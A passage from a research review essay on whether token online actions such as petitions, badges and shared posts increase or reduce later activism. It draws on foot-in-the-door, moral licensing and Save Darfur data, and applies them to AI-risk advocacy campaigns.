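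The students heard that their university was considering an unpopular change, in most places a rise in tuition fees, and that a committee would read what they wrote. Two groups had up to five minutes to write arguments for the change. The experimenter reminded one of these groups that taking part was voluntary, asked whether they were willing and gave them a consent form to sign, but just told the other group to begin. A third group received the reminder but suggested other topics for the university to look into.

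| Task | How free they felt to refuse (1–9) | Support for the change afterwards (1–9) | Discomfort while writing (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argue in favour, with a reminder of choice | 6.50 | 2.60 | 2.13 |
| Argue in favour, on instruction | 4.44 | 2.66 | 2.16 |
| Suggest other topics, with a reminder of choice | 6.91 | 2.14 | 1.87 |

The reminder made students feel freer but had no detectable effect on their opinion of the change. Support was 0.03 standard deviations lower with the reminder than without it, and the result makes even a small benefit from choice unlikely. Arguing in favour raised support by 0.26 standard deviations compared with suggesting other topics, though most students remained firmly opposed. Vaidis and colleagues analysed students in their assigned groups even if they refused to write or wrote against the change. Excluding those students gave much the same results.

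Students who argued in favour also felt more uncomfortable, as dissonance theory predicts. Vaidis and colleagues think this counts against self-perception, which doesn't involve discomfort. But among students who argued in favour after the reminder, those who felt worse ended up less favourable to the change, so discomfort may not explain why opinions shifted. Self-perception doesn't easily explain the result either, because under that theory people should learn more about their attitudes from an essay they felt free to refuse.

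Self-persuasion, which Vaidis and colleagues also consider, may be the best explanation. A student who spends five minutes thinking of reasons for higher fees may find one or two of them convincing, whether or not they chose the task. If this also happens in AI campaigns, supporters who write their own email to a lawmaker may persuade themselves more than those who send a template. The gain would probably be smaller than in the experiment, because supporters mostly agree with the message already and the experiment measured opinions only moments after the writing.

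### The dispute over the replication

Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones objected that students who were told to write still felt moderately free, so they too may have experienced dissonance. The replication team replied in *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) that nine earlier studies had recorded even higher feelings of freedom in that condition, and researchers had still interpreted those results as supporting the theory.

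Another commentary, *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control* (2024), reanalysed the data by how free each student reported feeling. Among students who argued in favour of the change, only those who felt highly free moved towards supporting it. The theory predicts this, but comparing students by how free they felt brings back the problem of selection. As Sleegers and colleagues point out, students with strong opinions may feel less free when asked to argue against them, and may also be less likely to change their minds.

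The Harmon-Joneses also suggested that an unrelated task at the start of the session could have weakened the effect. Sleegers and colleagues reply that people in everyday life have nearly always just been doing something else, so an effect this fragile would hardly ever appear outside a laboratory. Someone who signs a petition between two emails has also just been doing something else.

Sleegers and colleagues then looked at 104 studies that used this essay method. In the studies before the replication, groups had about 17 people on average, and no study averaged more than 70 per group. With 17 people per group, an experiment has less than a one in four chance of detecting an effect of the size typical in social psychology. The many positive findings are therefore hard to explain unless the true effect is unusually large or researchers left a lot of failures unpublished.

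None of this disproves dissonance theory, and Sleegers and colleagues say they weren't trying to. They tested one method, which measures opinions rather than willingness to do more for a cause. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a later commentary, discusses military conscription and fraternity hazing, which demand far more than a short essay. Dissonance theory predicts that people who suffer for a group will value it more, which could help a campaign keep supporters who have taken on its hardest work. But Aldo Cimino and Benjamin Thomas followed members of an American fraternity and found little sign that harsher hazing brought them closer together.

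### Several processes at once

Burger's 1999 review suggests that these results are mixed because a first request sets off several processes, some of which make people more likely to agree to the second request and others less likely. Self-perception and the wish for consistency usually increase agreement. Agreement may fall if people resent being pushed, feel that they have done their share, or hear that most others refused, which makes refusing seem normal.

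Burger found the technique most effective when people carried out the first request instead of merely agreeing to it, when it took some effort, and when the second request continued the first. Telling people that they were helpful, or that they supported the cause, also strengthened the effect. Paying them weakened it, as did telling them that few others had agreed. The technique looked least promising when the same person made the second request straight after the first. Burger tested this with Tanya Chartrand and Susan Pinckert, and people agreed less often than those who had received no first request.

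The Center for AI Safety's message tool has some of the conditions that favor agreement to a second request and one that works against it. People complete a real action by emailing a lawmaker, and sharing the tool continues that action, but the invitation to share comes immediately. Waiting a few days might work better with people the campaign can still reach. However, many visitors never return to a website, so the delay could lose more people than it persuades.

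An explanation that combines processes that increase later agreement with processes that reduce it can fit almost any result after the fact. Burger's conditions are useful to the extent that they predict new results. A campaign that wants to know whether to pause between requests would do better to randomly vary the delay among its own supporters.

### Is it fair to plan the sequence?

A campaign that makes a small request to weaken resistance to a large one uses people's wish to be consistent to get around their judgement. The foot-in-the-door effect comes from people who agree to the large request but would have refused if it had come first. In the lawn-sign experiment, they made up more than half of the most successful group. They had learnt almost nothing new about road safety between the two requests, and the main change was that someone had asked them to put up a three-inch sign.

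How serious the objection is depends partly on why people agree to more. A campaign helps people act on their own values if signing a petition makes them notice a concern they already had, but it pressures them if they volunteer because refusing would make them feel like hypocrites. The experiments don't establish which is more common, so an organiser can't safely assume the first. A campaign that presents its supporters to lawmakers as sincerely worried citizens has another reason to care how it won them over.

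One reply is that a campaign can show people all its steps, as PauseAI does. Someone who knows the whole sequence may still find it hard to refuse the next step, but they had a fair chance to decide whether to start.

No experiment seems to show that the effect survives this kind of disclosure. The closest evidence is Adena and Huck's finding that donors gave less to a first appeal when they thought another was likely, but that concerns the size of the first gift, not willingness to do something larger later. The explanations for the effect also lead to different predictions. If self-perception explains it, people might learn more about how much they care by signing in full knowledge of the larger requests, which would strengthen the effect. If the technique works by catching people before they have thought about refusing, disclosure should weaken it.

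A campaign could test whether signing a petition makes people more likely to volunteer, and whether showing them the later requests at the start changes that, by randomly dividing newcomers into three groups. One would receive no petition, another would receive only a petition, and the third would receive a petition along with the later requests. Some months later, all three would receive the same invitation to volunteer. The campaign should compare everyone assigned to each group, not just those who signed, because seeing the later requests may put some people off signing. If the third group produced as many volunteers as the second, the campaign would lose none by being open. If it produced fewer, some of the second group's volunteers would not have volunteered had they seen the later requests at the start, and the campaign would have to decide whether it wanted to recruit them that way.

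## Experiments on petitions, badges and later giving

Most of the two-request experiments began with a favour for a stranger, such as answering questions about soap. Critics of slacktivism worry more about token support, which takes even less effort and is often public. A few researchers have tested its effect directly by offering people a badge or a petition and then asking them for money or time. Some found that people did more afterwards and others that they did less, partly because the studies compared different groups of people.

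### Poppies worn and poppies in envelopes

Every November many Canadians wear a red poppy to remember soldiers who died in war. Kristofferson, White and Peloza used this custom in the first of five studies in *The Nature of Slacktivism* (2014). Some passers-by pinned on a free poppy, some took one in an envelope, and some were not offered one. A second person then asked all of them to give money to veterans. Later studies used other forms of token support, including a pin, a petition and a Facebook group, and some asked for volunteer time instead of money.

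People generally helped more after a private act of support than after a public one. Kristofferson and colleagues think this is because wearing a poppy already satisfies the wish to look good. When the poppy is in an envelope and nobody sees it, they think the act is more likely to make people consider their own values, which they can then live up to by donating.

If this is right, a charity should be able to get more help from public supporters by drawing attention to values. Kristofferson and colleagues found that when they stressed the values people shared with the charity, public supporters helped about as much as private ones. The gap between the two groups also depended on how connected people already felt to the cause.

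These results are weaker evidence for slacktivism than the title suggests. Moussaoui and colleagues point out that in the first and third studies, people who performed a token act did not differ significantly from people who performed none. So the charity may have lost nothing by handing out poppies to wear, and it may have gained something from the envelopes. Moussaoui and colleagues also cite only the first and fifth studies as observing behaviour instead of stated intentions.

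Another possible explanation for the envelopes is that people who take a poppy in one donate out of a sense of debt. They have received a present and, unlike people who wear the poppy, haven't done the charity a favour by advertising it. That wouldn't help a campaign with a petition, because people who sign one don't receive a present.

### Who signed, and who was asked to

In *Does Slacktivism Hurt Activism?* (2013), Lee and Hsieh ran an online experiment with 759 Americans using two petitions from the White House website, one for a ban on assault rifles and the other against it. The petitions had appeared soon after a gunman killed 12 people at a cinema in Aurora, Colorado, in July 2012.

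Everyone registered on the petition site and read the petition that matched their own view. Lee and Hsieh invited a randomly chosen 529 of the 759 participants to sign it, and 329 (62 percent) did. They then told all the participants that one in ten of them would receive a $5 bonus, and asked how much of it they would give to charity if they won. Half the participants could give to a group on their side of the gun debate, either the National Rifle Association or the Brady Campaign. The rest could give to Reading Is Fundamental, an education charity.

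The table gives the share of participants who promised a donation and the average amount promised, counting those who promised nothing as zero. The averages are calculated from the shares and amounts that Lee and Hsieh published.

| Group | Gun group: share | Gun group: average | Reading charity: share | Reading charity: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not invited to sign | 46% | $0.78 | 59% | $1.17 |
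| Invited and signed | 63% | $1.20 | 64% | $1.43 |
| Invited and declined | 42% | $0.84 | 55% | $1.41 |
| Everyone invited | 55% | $1.07 | 60% | $1.42 |

Lee and Hsieh concluded that people who signed the petition were more likely to give to the related gun group than those who had not been invited to sign, which they attribute to a wish to be consistent. They also concluded that, among people who gave anything to the reading charity, those who had declined to sign gave more than those who had not been invited ($2.58 against $1.99). They call this "moral cleansing", in which people who feel bad about one failure try to make up for it elsewhere.

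But people chose whether to sign, so both conclusions are subject to selection bias. Lee and Hsieh adjusted for age, sex, education, past giving and attitudes, and signers' odds of giving to the gun group were still 1.9 times as high. Adjustment can only account for differences the researchers measured, though, and a questionnaire may not capture how ready someone is to act.

The invitation was random, so the difference between the first and last rows estimates its effect. The share who gave to the gun group was 9 percentage points higher among invited people, a difference that could be due to chance. On average, invited people promised 29 cents more to the gun group and 26 cents more to the charity that teaches children to read. If signing made people act more consistently on guns, the invitation should have raised giving to the gun group more than giving to the reading charity, but it seems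 to have raised both by about the same amount.

The cleansing result also disappears in these averages, which include people who gave nothing. Decliners promised the reading charity $1.41 and signers promised $1.43. Lee and Hsieh suggest that campaigners could make an excessive request on one issue, expecting a refusal, and then ask for help with an unrelated one. That plan is risky because it relies on a difference that appears only among donors.

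The invitation raised the average promise to the two charities combined from $0.98 to $1.25, a statistically significant increase. This is the best evidence in the experiment, and it counts against the fear that asking for signatures reduces giving. But the sums were small. Participants had a one in ten chance of winning $5, so even promising all of it meant giving up only 50 cents on average. Lee and Hsieh think moral licensing might appear if the second act cost more.

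The researchers also asked how likely people were to take ten kinds of political action in future. Compared with people who had not been invited to sign, signers were more willing to sign another petition and to write to the government, but no more willing to attend a protest or volunteer. The result for letters is the most interesting for AI risk campaigns, but the difference was modest and, with ten actions tested, could easily be due to chance. People had also again chosen whether to sign, so signers may already have been more willing to write.

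This problem is worse in surveys. Lee and Hsieh cite a survey of 2,000 Americans in which people who took part in slacktivism were twice as likely as others to volunteer.

### The petition experiment in Singapore

An experiment at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore found the opposite. *The moral license of a click* (2023), by Nuri Kim, Hye Kyung Kim and their students, reports that 193 student participants were less likely to donate if they had signed an online petition. According to NTU's *Signing online petitions dampens donations* (2024), participants first ranked care for the elderly, mental health awareness and plastic waste by how much they supported each cause. The researchers invited some of them to sign a petition for their top cause, such as one for a charge on plastic bags, then asked everyone how much of their S$10 payment they would donate to that cause. Signers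 were half as likely to give as participants who had not signed.

The researchers randomly assigned students to sign in public, sign in private or not sign at all, so the experiment is better evidence about signing than Lee and Hsieh's comparison of signers with everyone else. A few students may have refused to sign, but even if the researchers left them out, selection would probably not explain the result, because the remaining signers would have been keener and should have given more.

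The size of the drop depends on whether "half as likely" refers to the share of students who gave or to the odds of giving, since people often use the phrase for both. Suppose that 60 percent of the students who saw no petition gave something. If signing halved the share, 30 percent of signers gave, and if it halved the odds, about 43 percent did. With three groups of equal size, a drop to 30 percent would be hard to attribute to chance, while a drop to 43 percent would only just be statistically significant.

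Both this experiment and Lee and Hsieh's followed a petition with a request to donate to a related cause, so the similarity of the two acts can't explain why the results differ. The cost of giving might explain it, because the Singapore students were deciding about money they had earned, whereas the Americans were deciding about a bonus that nine in ten would never receive. Culture is a less promising explanation. Donnelly and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis that found stronger moral licensing in Western samples, which would predict a larger fall in giving in the United States.

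Visibility also had a different effect than it had with the poppies. In Singapore, among students who pay close attention to the impression they make, those who signed in public had higher donation intentions than those who signed in private. On Kristofferson and colleagues' account, a public act should especially satisfy such students' wish to look good, leaving them less reason to donate. Perhaps they worried about looking like hypocrites if they gave nothing after signing. The researchers suggest that charities ask people to donate first and then share the donation online.

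### Comments, videos and slogans

In a 2015 study by Schumann and Klein, people who were asked to post a comment on a campaign's website were also less willing to join an offline action than people who had only looked at the site. Moussaoui and colleagues describe the study as one of the rare experiments to find such a fall compared with a group that took no action. Posting a comment takes more effort than clicking and may involve some thought about the issue, so the result suggests that extra effort doesn't always prevent the fall.

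The "reverse slacktivism" study, *Sharing beyond Slacktivism* (Lane and Dal Cin, 2017), used a realistic simulated Facebook app. According to Wadley's *Slacktivism doesn't mean you're not engaging in real world efforts*, 178 students watched three videos about social causes and chose one to post. The researchers randomly assigned them to post it either on their own Facebook page or anonymously on someone else's.

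Students who posted under their own names were more willing to volunteer for the cause, but only if they rarely used social media for causes. Lane and Dal Cin had expected the opposite, so it is less likely that their expectations biased how they read the data.

But the study had no group that shared nothing, so anonymous sharing may simply have made students less willing to help. The study also measured how willing students said they were, and a student who has just endorsed a cause in front of friends may find it awkward to tell a researcher that they wouldn't help.

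Moussaoui and colleagues tried to settle the interns' argument by changing people's motives. They asked some participants to imagine helping an old person, which was supposed to make them want to help, and others to imagine trying to impress a job interviewer, which was supposed to make them want to look good. Some participants then performed a token act for blood donation, while others did not.

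In the first of three experiments, students accepted a badge as the token act and were then asked to spend a few hours on a campus campaign. After the helping story, students who received a badge had about four times the odds of volunteering. After the interview story, the badge made no detectable difference. Even with 184 participants, the difference between the two stories could still be due to chance. Most of the students who accepted a badge never wore it, but this can't have affected their answers because they were asked to volunteer straight away.

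The second experiment, with 145 people online, asked for a slogan instead and found no effect on intentions to give blood. The third used slogans again, two weeks before a real blood drive, and 154 students later reported whether they had tried to donate. The helping story made no difference this time, but after the interview story, the slogan writers' odds of trying to donate were 10 percent of the odds for those who hadn't written slogans. The confidence interval runs from 1 to 93 percent, so the effect could be enormous or trivial.

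Each half of the theory was thus supported in one experiment but not in the other two. When Moussaoui and colleagues pooled all three, the token act raised later support by 0.31 standard deviations after the helping story and lowered it by 0.26 after the interview story. Both estimates are compatible with zero, and the researchers call the effects "undetermined". The stories may also have been too weak to work as intended. In the second experiment, participants scored slightly higher on wanting to look good after the helping story than after the interview story.

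Asking people about their motives doesn't reliably reveal them. An essay in Tortoise (2014), a Princeton journal, cites a survey in which 84 percent of people said they shared things online to support causes they cared about. Some may also have wanted to impress their friends, which is harder to admit in a survey.

### How much moral licensing is left

The pessimism in the slacktivism studies comes from a larger body of research on moral licensing, much of which has little to do with campaigns. That research began with a 2001 experiment in which Benoît Monin and Dale Miller found that people who had picked a Black applicant for one job were more likely to recommend a white applicant for another. Later researchers measured cheating, luxury purchases and willingness to eat chocolate pie.

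In *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (2015), Blanken and colleagues averaged 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found a licensing effect of 0.31 standard deviations. An experiment needs about 165 people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size, but the average study had only about 81 people in total. Published studies also tended to find larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests that studies that failed to find an effect were less likely to be published.

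Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, tried to correct for the missing failures. One of their methods fits a line through the results:

*effect = b₀ + b₁ × standard error*

The standard error measures how imprecise a study is, and it is largest in small studies. If journals publish small studies mainly when their results are striking, small studies will appear to find larger effects, and *b₁* will be positive. *b₀* estimates what a perfectly precise study would find. When the line indicates a real effect, researchers fit it again with the square of the standard error, which gives a less biased estimate.

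The average effect in Kuper and Bott's data was 0.27 before any correction. The line gave −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. A second method, which estimates how likely researchers are to publish a result that isn't statistically significant, gave 0.18. Kuper and Bott think −0.05 may be too low and 0.18 too high. They also corrected errors in the earlier data. One meta-analysis had entered an effect of about 0.5 as more than 3, apparently because the original paper had mislabelled its standard errors as standard deviations.

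Results from large experiments are closer to the lower estimates. Two sets of studies, with 801 and 1,274 participants, found no licensing. A project that repeated Monin and Miller's experiment with 3,134 people found a licensing effect of 0.15 standard deviations, about half the 2015 average.

Donnelly and colleagues tried to replicate 25 findings online, generally with 2.5 times as many participants as the original studies. Most of the replications found no effect. Two showed licensing, one only marginally, and five showed consistency, with people behaving better after behaving well. All five were about charitable giving or the environment, which are closer to campaigning than hiring decisions or tax returns are. Most of the original experiments were too small to be reliable. The median original study had about an 11 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one its replication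 found.

The replications might have missed licensing that happens when people are being watched, because participants took part online, unobserved. Rotella and colleagues, in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, analysed 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. After correcting for publication bias, they estimated a licensing effect of 0.51 standard deviations when other people could observe the participants and −0.01 when nobody could. When participants were observed, the data were about nine times as likely if licensing exists as if it doesn't. When they were unobserved, the data were about nine times as likely if it doesn't exist as if it does.

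An effect of 0.51 would be a serious problem for public token acts, because it is slightly larger than the average foot-in-the-door effect in Ferguson and colleagues' analysis and in the opposite direction. But the experiments Rotella and colleagues compared may also have differed in other ways. Ferguson and colleagues found reliable licensing only when the later act was bad, so the figure may not apply to people deciding whether to volunteer.

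### Where the results part ways

The table lists what each token-support experiment compared. Only some of these experiments can show whether a token act is better or worse than doing nothing.

| Token act | Compared with | Later measure | Help after the token act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wearing a poppy | Taking one in an envelope | Money for veterans | Lower |
| Wearing a poppy | No poppy | Money for veterans | No clear difference |
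| Invitation to sign a gun petition | Reading it without an invitation | Share of a possible bonus | Higher |
| Signing a petition in Singapore | No petition | Share of a payment | Lower |
| Posting a comment | Looking at the website | Willingness to act offline | Lower |
| Sharing a video by name | Sharing it anonymously | Willingness to volunteer | Higher |
| Accepting a badge or writing a slogan | Neither | Volunteering or giving blood | Undetermined |

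The poppy studies and Rotella and colleagues' analysis suggest that being seen doing the first act leads people to do less later, while the shared video and part of the Singapore experiment suggest the opposite. One possible reason is that the audiences differed. Someone asking for a donation can see from a poppy that the wearer has already done something, whereas friends who see a Facebook post may later notice whether its author does anything more. Moussaoui and colleagues make the related point that a new requester who didn't see the first act may renew people's wish to make a good impression. None of these experiments separated the two kinds of audience.

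The effect of delay is even harder to judge, because nearly all the later requests came within minutes. The main exception is the blood drive, where one of the two groups showed a fall after two weeks. Donnelly and colleagues list several proposals, including that people use recent good deeds as an excuse but treat distant ones as evidence of who they are. They add that researchers don't understand the conditions well, and their own replications give little reason to trust any of the proposed ones yet.

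These experiments give little support to self-perception theory's prediction that a token act helps most when the next request is about the same cause. The invitation to sign a gun petition raised giving to a reading charity almost as much as giving to a gun group, and the fall in Singapore occurred within a single cause. Xiao, Li and Au (2024) also found no evidence that good behaviour gives people less licence to behave badly in a different area than in the same one. Their outcome was the expression of possibly prejudiced preferences, so the result is better evidence about how people excuse their behaviour than about whether they volunteer.

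For anyone hoping to build a movement, the main limitation of these experiments is that they measured small gifts, stated intentions and single acts of help, and none followed people through months of regular work. Even a reliable fall in donations minutes after a petition might disappear within a week. It might also understate the long-term harm, if people who feel they have done their share stop opening the campaign's emails.

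### A public post and a private email

None of these experiments was about AI, so applying them to AI risk campaigns is inference. A private email to a lawmaker looks somewhat safer than a public post as a first step. Only the lawmaker's office sees the email, so it does little for the sender's reputation among friends, and Rotella and colleagues found no licensing when people acted unobserved. The Singapore result is a reason for caution, because some signers there had signed in private.

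Sharing can still be worthwhile if it reduces the sender's motivation but brings in enough new people. Suppose 200 people post about the email they have just sent, and 10 of them would otherwise have gone on to weekly tasks. If posting halved that number, the campaign would lose five people. If 2 percent of new senders take up weekly tasks, the posts would have to bring in 250 new senders to replace them. That is more than one per post, which few ordinary posts achieve. But if posting has no effect on the people who do it, even one new sender is a gain.

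The wording of a post may also matter. In the Center for AI Safety's ready-made text, the sender celebrates having acted: "today I actually did something about it". A post about why the sender is worried would put values first. In Kristofferson and colleagues' work, putting values first removed the disadvantage of public support. Friends would probably also learn more about AI from such a post.

A campaign could also follow the Singapore researchers' advice and invite people to take on weekly tasks before asking them to share anything. Since an immediate second request may backfire, the campaign could send the invitation a few days after supporters email the lawmaker, and ask for a public post only after they have answered the invitation.

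## The Save Darfur cause on Facebook

The experiments on badges and petitions mostly followed people for a few minutes. *The Structure of Online Activism* (Lewis, Gray and Meierhenrich, 2014) uses records covering 989 days and more than a million supporters of a campaign against mass killing in Darfur, a region of western Sudan. The records show what people did after joining, but they include only people who joined, so they can't show whether joining led people to do more or less than they otherwise would have.

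The campaign used Causes, an application through which Facebook users could join a cause, invite friends and give money. Joining was free and took one click. The Save Darfur cause opened on 15 May 2007. Lewis and colleagues had data on everyone who was still a member on 27 January 2010: when each member had joined, who had recruited them, whom they had recruited and what they had given. The researchers didn't know members' ages or locations, or what members did for Darfur elsewhere.

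### Recruiting and giving

The cause had 1,174,612 members, who had given $90,776 in total, or about 7.7 cents each. Lewis and colleagues counted donors and recruiters only among the 1,085,463 members who had joined at least 300 days before the records ended, so that everyone had time to act. Of these, 99.76 percent never gave and 72 percent never recruited anyone.

That leaves about 2,600 donors. Their gifts averaged $29.06, and 95 percent of the donors gave only once. About 140 people in a group of more than a million gave more than once.

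Recruiting was much more common than giving. About 300,000 members brought in at least one other person, although nearly half of these recruited only one. According to Science News' *Online causes may attract more clicks than commitments*, the site didn't prompt members to recruit. Across the whole cause, members recruited an average of 0.81 people each, and a simple formula shows what that did for its size:

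*total members = people who joined unprompted ÷ (1 − recruits per member)*

About 225,000 people joined unprompted, and recruiting brought the total to a little over five times that number. Members recruited fewer than one person each on average, so each round of invitations brought in fewer people than the last, and growth would stop once people no longer joined unprompted. Nearly two thirds of members had joined by the end of 2007, and membership had largely levelled off by the end of the records.

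Lewis and colleagues compare the 0.24 percent who gave with the 2 to 8 percent who typically respond to a fundraising letter. They add that the Save Darfur Coalition, the alliance of advocacy groups behind the campaign, raised more than $1 million by post in the 2008 fiscal year. The comparison of rates is somewhat unfair to Facebook because, in one of the experiments they cite for the postal figures, Dean Karlan and John List wrote only to people who had given to the charity before. Letters also cost money to send, while a Facebook member cost the campaign almost nothing.

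### How much depended on a few people

The most active recruiter brought in 1,196 members, and the most generous donor gave $2,500, or 2.8 percent of all the money raised. Lewis and colleagues also calculated that without the most influential 1 percent of members and everyone they recruited, directly or indirectly, the cause would have had 63 percent fewer members and raised 47 percent less money.

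This calculation exaggerates how much the top 1 percent did themselves. If Ann recruits only Bob, and Bob recruits 500 people, removing Ann removes all 501, though she recruited only one of them. Some of the 500 might also have joined through another friend. The number of repeat donors is better evidence that the cause depended on a few people, because it doesn't credit anyone with what others did.

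The average gift of 7.7 cents per member describes almost nobody, since nearly all members gave nothing and a few gave about $29. The top donor gave as much as 32,000 average members combined. Luck also matters a lot in small campaigns. At a donation rate of 0.24 percent, a group with 1,000 members would get two or three donors on average, but would have about a 9 percent chance of getting none.

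Keeping a few donors can therefore raise more money than gaining many members. American charities usually retain about one in five first-time donors. If the same share of the cause's one-time donors had made a second gift of average size, it would have raised roughly $14,000 more. At 7.7 cents per member, raising that much would have taken about 185,000 extra members.

Members who recruited others were nearly four times as likely to donate as members who didn't. Recruiters were 28 percent of members, so they made up about 60 percent of donors. An organiser with limited time who is looking for donors should probably contact recruiters first, though only about one in 190 gave.

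### Unprompted and recruited members

The odds of donating were 3.6 times as high for people who joined unprompted as for those recruited by a member, but their odds of recruiting others were only slightly higher. If the donation ratio holds for the whole group, about one in 175 unprompted members gave, compared with one in 620 recruits. The difference is probably because people who join unprompted already care more about the cause. Recruits still made up about half of the donors because there were many more of them.

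Recruits had about seven times the odds of giving if the person who recruited them had also given. Donors may have persuaded their friends, or generous people may have generous friends. Meierhenrich, replying to a comment on the paper by Lewis and colleagues, said the data could not distinguish between these explanations.

For each additional person a member recruited, the odds that any one of those recruits would give fell by 0.5 percent, presumably because the member had been less selective. Someone with 110 recruits would therefore have recruits with about 40 percent lower odds of giving than someone with ten, but the 110 would still include more donors. Recruits were also more likely to give if their recruiter had been a member for longer before recruiting them, which Lewis and colleagues interpret as a sign of a more deliberate invitation.

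### Did later members do less?

Lewis and colleagues conclude that over time "more and more people did less and less", based on a steep fall in daily giving and recruiting per member. That decline doesn't show that later joiners were less committed than early ones, because the calculation divides each day's activity by the total number of people who had joined by then.

If a cause gains 1,000 members every month, and two of each month's new members give once, straight after joining, it receives two gifts per 1,000 members in the first month and two per 10,000 in the tenth. The rate falls by 90 percent even though the newest members are as generous as the first. Something like this probably explains part of the decline in Save Darfur's donation rate, since nearly all its donors gave only once.

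The totals don't suggest that later joiners were much less generous. By the end of 2007, the cause had gained 64 percent of its eventual members and raised 59 percent of its eventual money, about 7 cents per member. After that it raised nearly 9 cents for each new member, though some of this money came from people who had joined earlier. The number of people joining clearly fell, and existing members rarely gave again. Lewis told Science News that occasional fundraising emails didn't change the trend.

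### What the records could not see

The study's best-known claim is that Facebook "conjured an illusion of activism". In a comment on the paper by Lewis and colleagues, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci objected that the study measured only what people did on one website. A teenager who joined the cause might never have donated but still have become politically active because of Darfur. Tufekci also wasn't sure how more donations would have saved Darfur, and thought many members might have shared that doubt.

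Lewis replied that recruiting one friend or giving one dollar took so little effort that people who did neither were unlikely to be doing much elsewhere. That is a reasonable guess about most of the million members. But if just 1 percent of members were active offline, they would outnumber the donors four to one without changing the records.

Members may also have done their share before they joined. Bridgit Evans, who worked as a strategist in the Save Darfur movement, commented that public activism peaked in 2006, when more than a million Americans signed postcards to President Bush and, by Evans's count, over 100,000 people attended a rally in Washington. The Facebook cause opened the following year. Someone who had already signed a postcard and travelled to the rally may have joined as a late gesture of support rather than as a first step toward doing more.

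Other critics blamed the platform. Evans said campaigners knew that raising money through Causes was nearly impossible because people didn't trust it with their donations, and that campaigners tried to move supporters to email lists instead. The political scientist David Karpf pointed out that Causes was a business that sold charities the names of potential supporters, so it had good reason to make joining easier than anything else. On this view, the company's business plan partly caused the low rate of giving.

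Figures for the whole Causes platform support these critics. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Facebook’s ‘Causes’ Has Yet to Provide Big Fund-Raising Gains* (2009) reported that by April 2009 more than 25 million people had joined a cause, but less than 1 percent had given through the application. Only a tiny fraction of the 179,000 charities using Causes had raised $1,000. Save Darfur's $90,776 was therefore unusually high for the platform, though poor for a cause with a million members.

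A large membership may also be valuable in itself. Good Authority explains that many advocacy groups expect officials to take more notice of a cause when it gets more attention, and a million names is an easy figure to show a lawmaker. Lewis and colleagues accept that they couldn't measure this symbolic effect. They also suggest that, because the cause's page displayed its size, members may have assumed that a million other people would do the work. Nobody tested this, but a campaign could by showing the total to a random half of its visitors.

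The best evidence that barely active supporters are valuable comes from Twitter. In *The Critical Periphery in the Growth of Social Protests*, Barberá, Wang and colleagues (2015) analysed 30 million messages about the 2013 protests in Istanbul's Gezi Park. They sorted users into layers by how densely retweets connected them, then removed the layers one at a time, starting with the least connected. They measured the protest's reach as the combined number of followers of everyone who posted. Removing the five least connected layers cut that reach by slightly more than half.

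This happened largely because less active users far outnumbered active ones and had about as many followers each. The measure counts someone three times if they follow three participants, and it doesn't show whether anyone read the messages or joined the protest. It does show that a campaign trying to spread news quickly would lose a lot of its potential audience by ignoring people who post only once. Someone who clicks to join a cause without mentioning it to anyone adds much less to that audience.

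### Records from petition websites

Later studies of petition websites also found that a small minority did much of the signing, though how small varied a good deal.

| Website | Users studied | Signed only once | Most active users | Their share of signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change.org | 21,280 | 33% | 4.6% | 51% |
| German parliament | 1,322,514 | 68% | 1% | 25% |
| lapetition.be, users in France | 843,886 | 78% | 2.2% | 32% |

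The Change.org figures come from *How Activists Are Both Born and Made* (2015). Huang, Suh and colleagues sampled people who had opened accounts in 2010 and early 2011 and followed their signatures until September 2014 to learn whether heavy signers were different from the start or became more active with experience.

They found some support for both. Of people who signed at least five petitions on their first visit, 22 percent went on to sign on more than 20 separate occasions, compared with 8 percent of those who began with one signature. But so many people began with one signature that they made up about 1,300 of the roughly 2,100 who signed on more than 20 occasions. A campaign that followed up only with its most enthusiastic newcomers would therefore have missed most of its long-term signers.

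The same people also signed more often over time, and the gap between their visits shrank by about 8 percent each time their number of visits doubled. Fixed differences between people can't explain this change, but the growth of Change.org could, since the site had more petitions to offer every year. Its targeting of petitions to users was also improving. Huang and colleagues interviewed 14 signers, who rarely visited unless an email or a Facebook post prompted them. Those prompts may be one reason so few Change.org users stopped at one signature.

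Free time seems to matter as well. *Power users in online democracy* (Bright, Bermudez and colleagues, 2019) studied the French-language site lapetition.be and found that people who signed more than 100 petitions were much more likely to be retired or unemployed than people who signed one. The first petition they signed was also more likely to go on to collect many signatures. Bright and colleagues conclude that websites should try to give newcomers an early success. That may be good advice, but popular petitions may just attract a different kind of person.

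The German records partly contradict the idea that results depend on a few enthusiasts. In *Birds of a feather petition together?*, Puschmann, Bastos and Schmidt (2017) found that the most active 1 percent of signers supplied 25 percent of all signatures but only 9 percent of those on the 50 largest petitions. People who signed only one petition supplied 35 percent of the signatures on those 50. They also supplied 85 percent of the signatures on a petition to let Turkish tourists visit without a visa, which mattered to families who otherwise took no part in online petitioning. A campaign that needs 50,000 signatures for a parliamentary hearing has to reach people like these, who may never sign another petition.

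Signing many petitions is also different from becoming more involved in one cause. The most frequent Change.org signers in Australia supported a broad range of issues, according to *Online petitioning and politics*, and some of the most frequent German signers signed dozens of unrelated petitions in a single day. Someone can sign 100 petitions without attending a meeting or giving a dollar, so these records confirm that a small share of people account for much of the activity, but they don't show that small actions lead to larger ones.

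M+R Benchmarks, an annual study of nonprofits, offers a closer comparison with Save Darfur. Its 2026 edition drew on 180 nonprofits, according to NonProfit PRO's *M+R Benchmarks 2026* (2026). About 1.4 percent of recipients responded to an email asking them to take a political action, slightly below ControlAI's 2 percent. TrueSense's *What the 2026 M+R Benchmarks Reveal About Nonprofit Fundraising* reports that about 0.34 percent of the subscribers who took such an action went on to donate. That is close to Save Darfur's 0.24 percent, even though these nonprofits could email their supporters directly and didn't depend on Causes.

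## Field experiments on voting and protest

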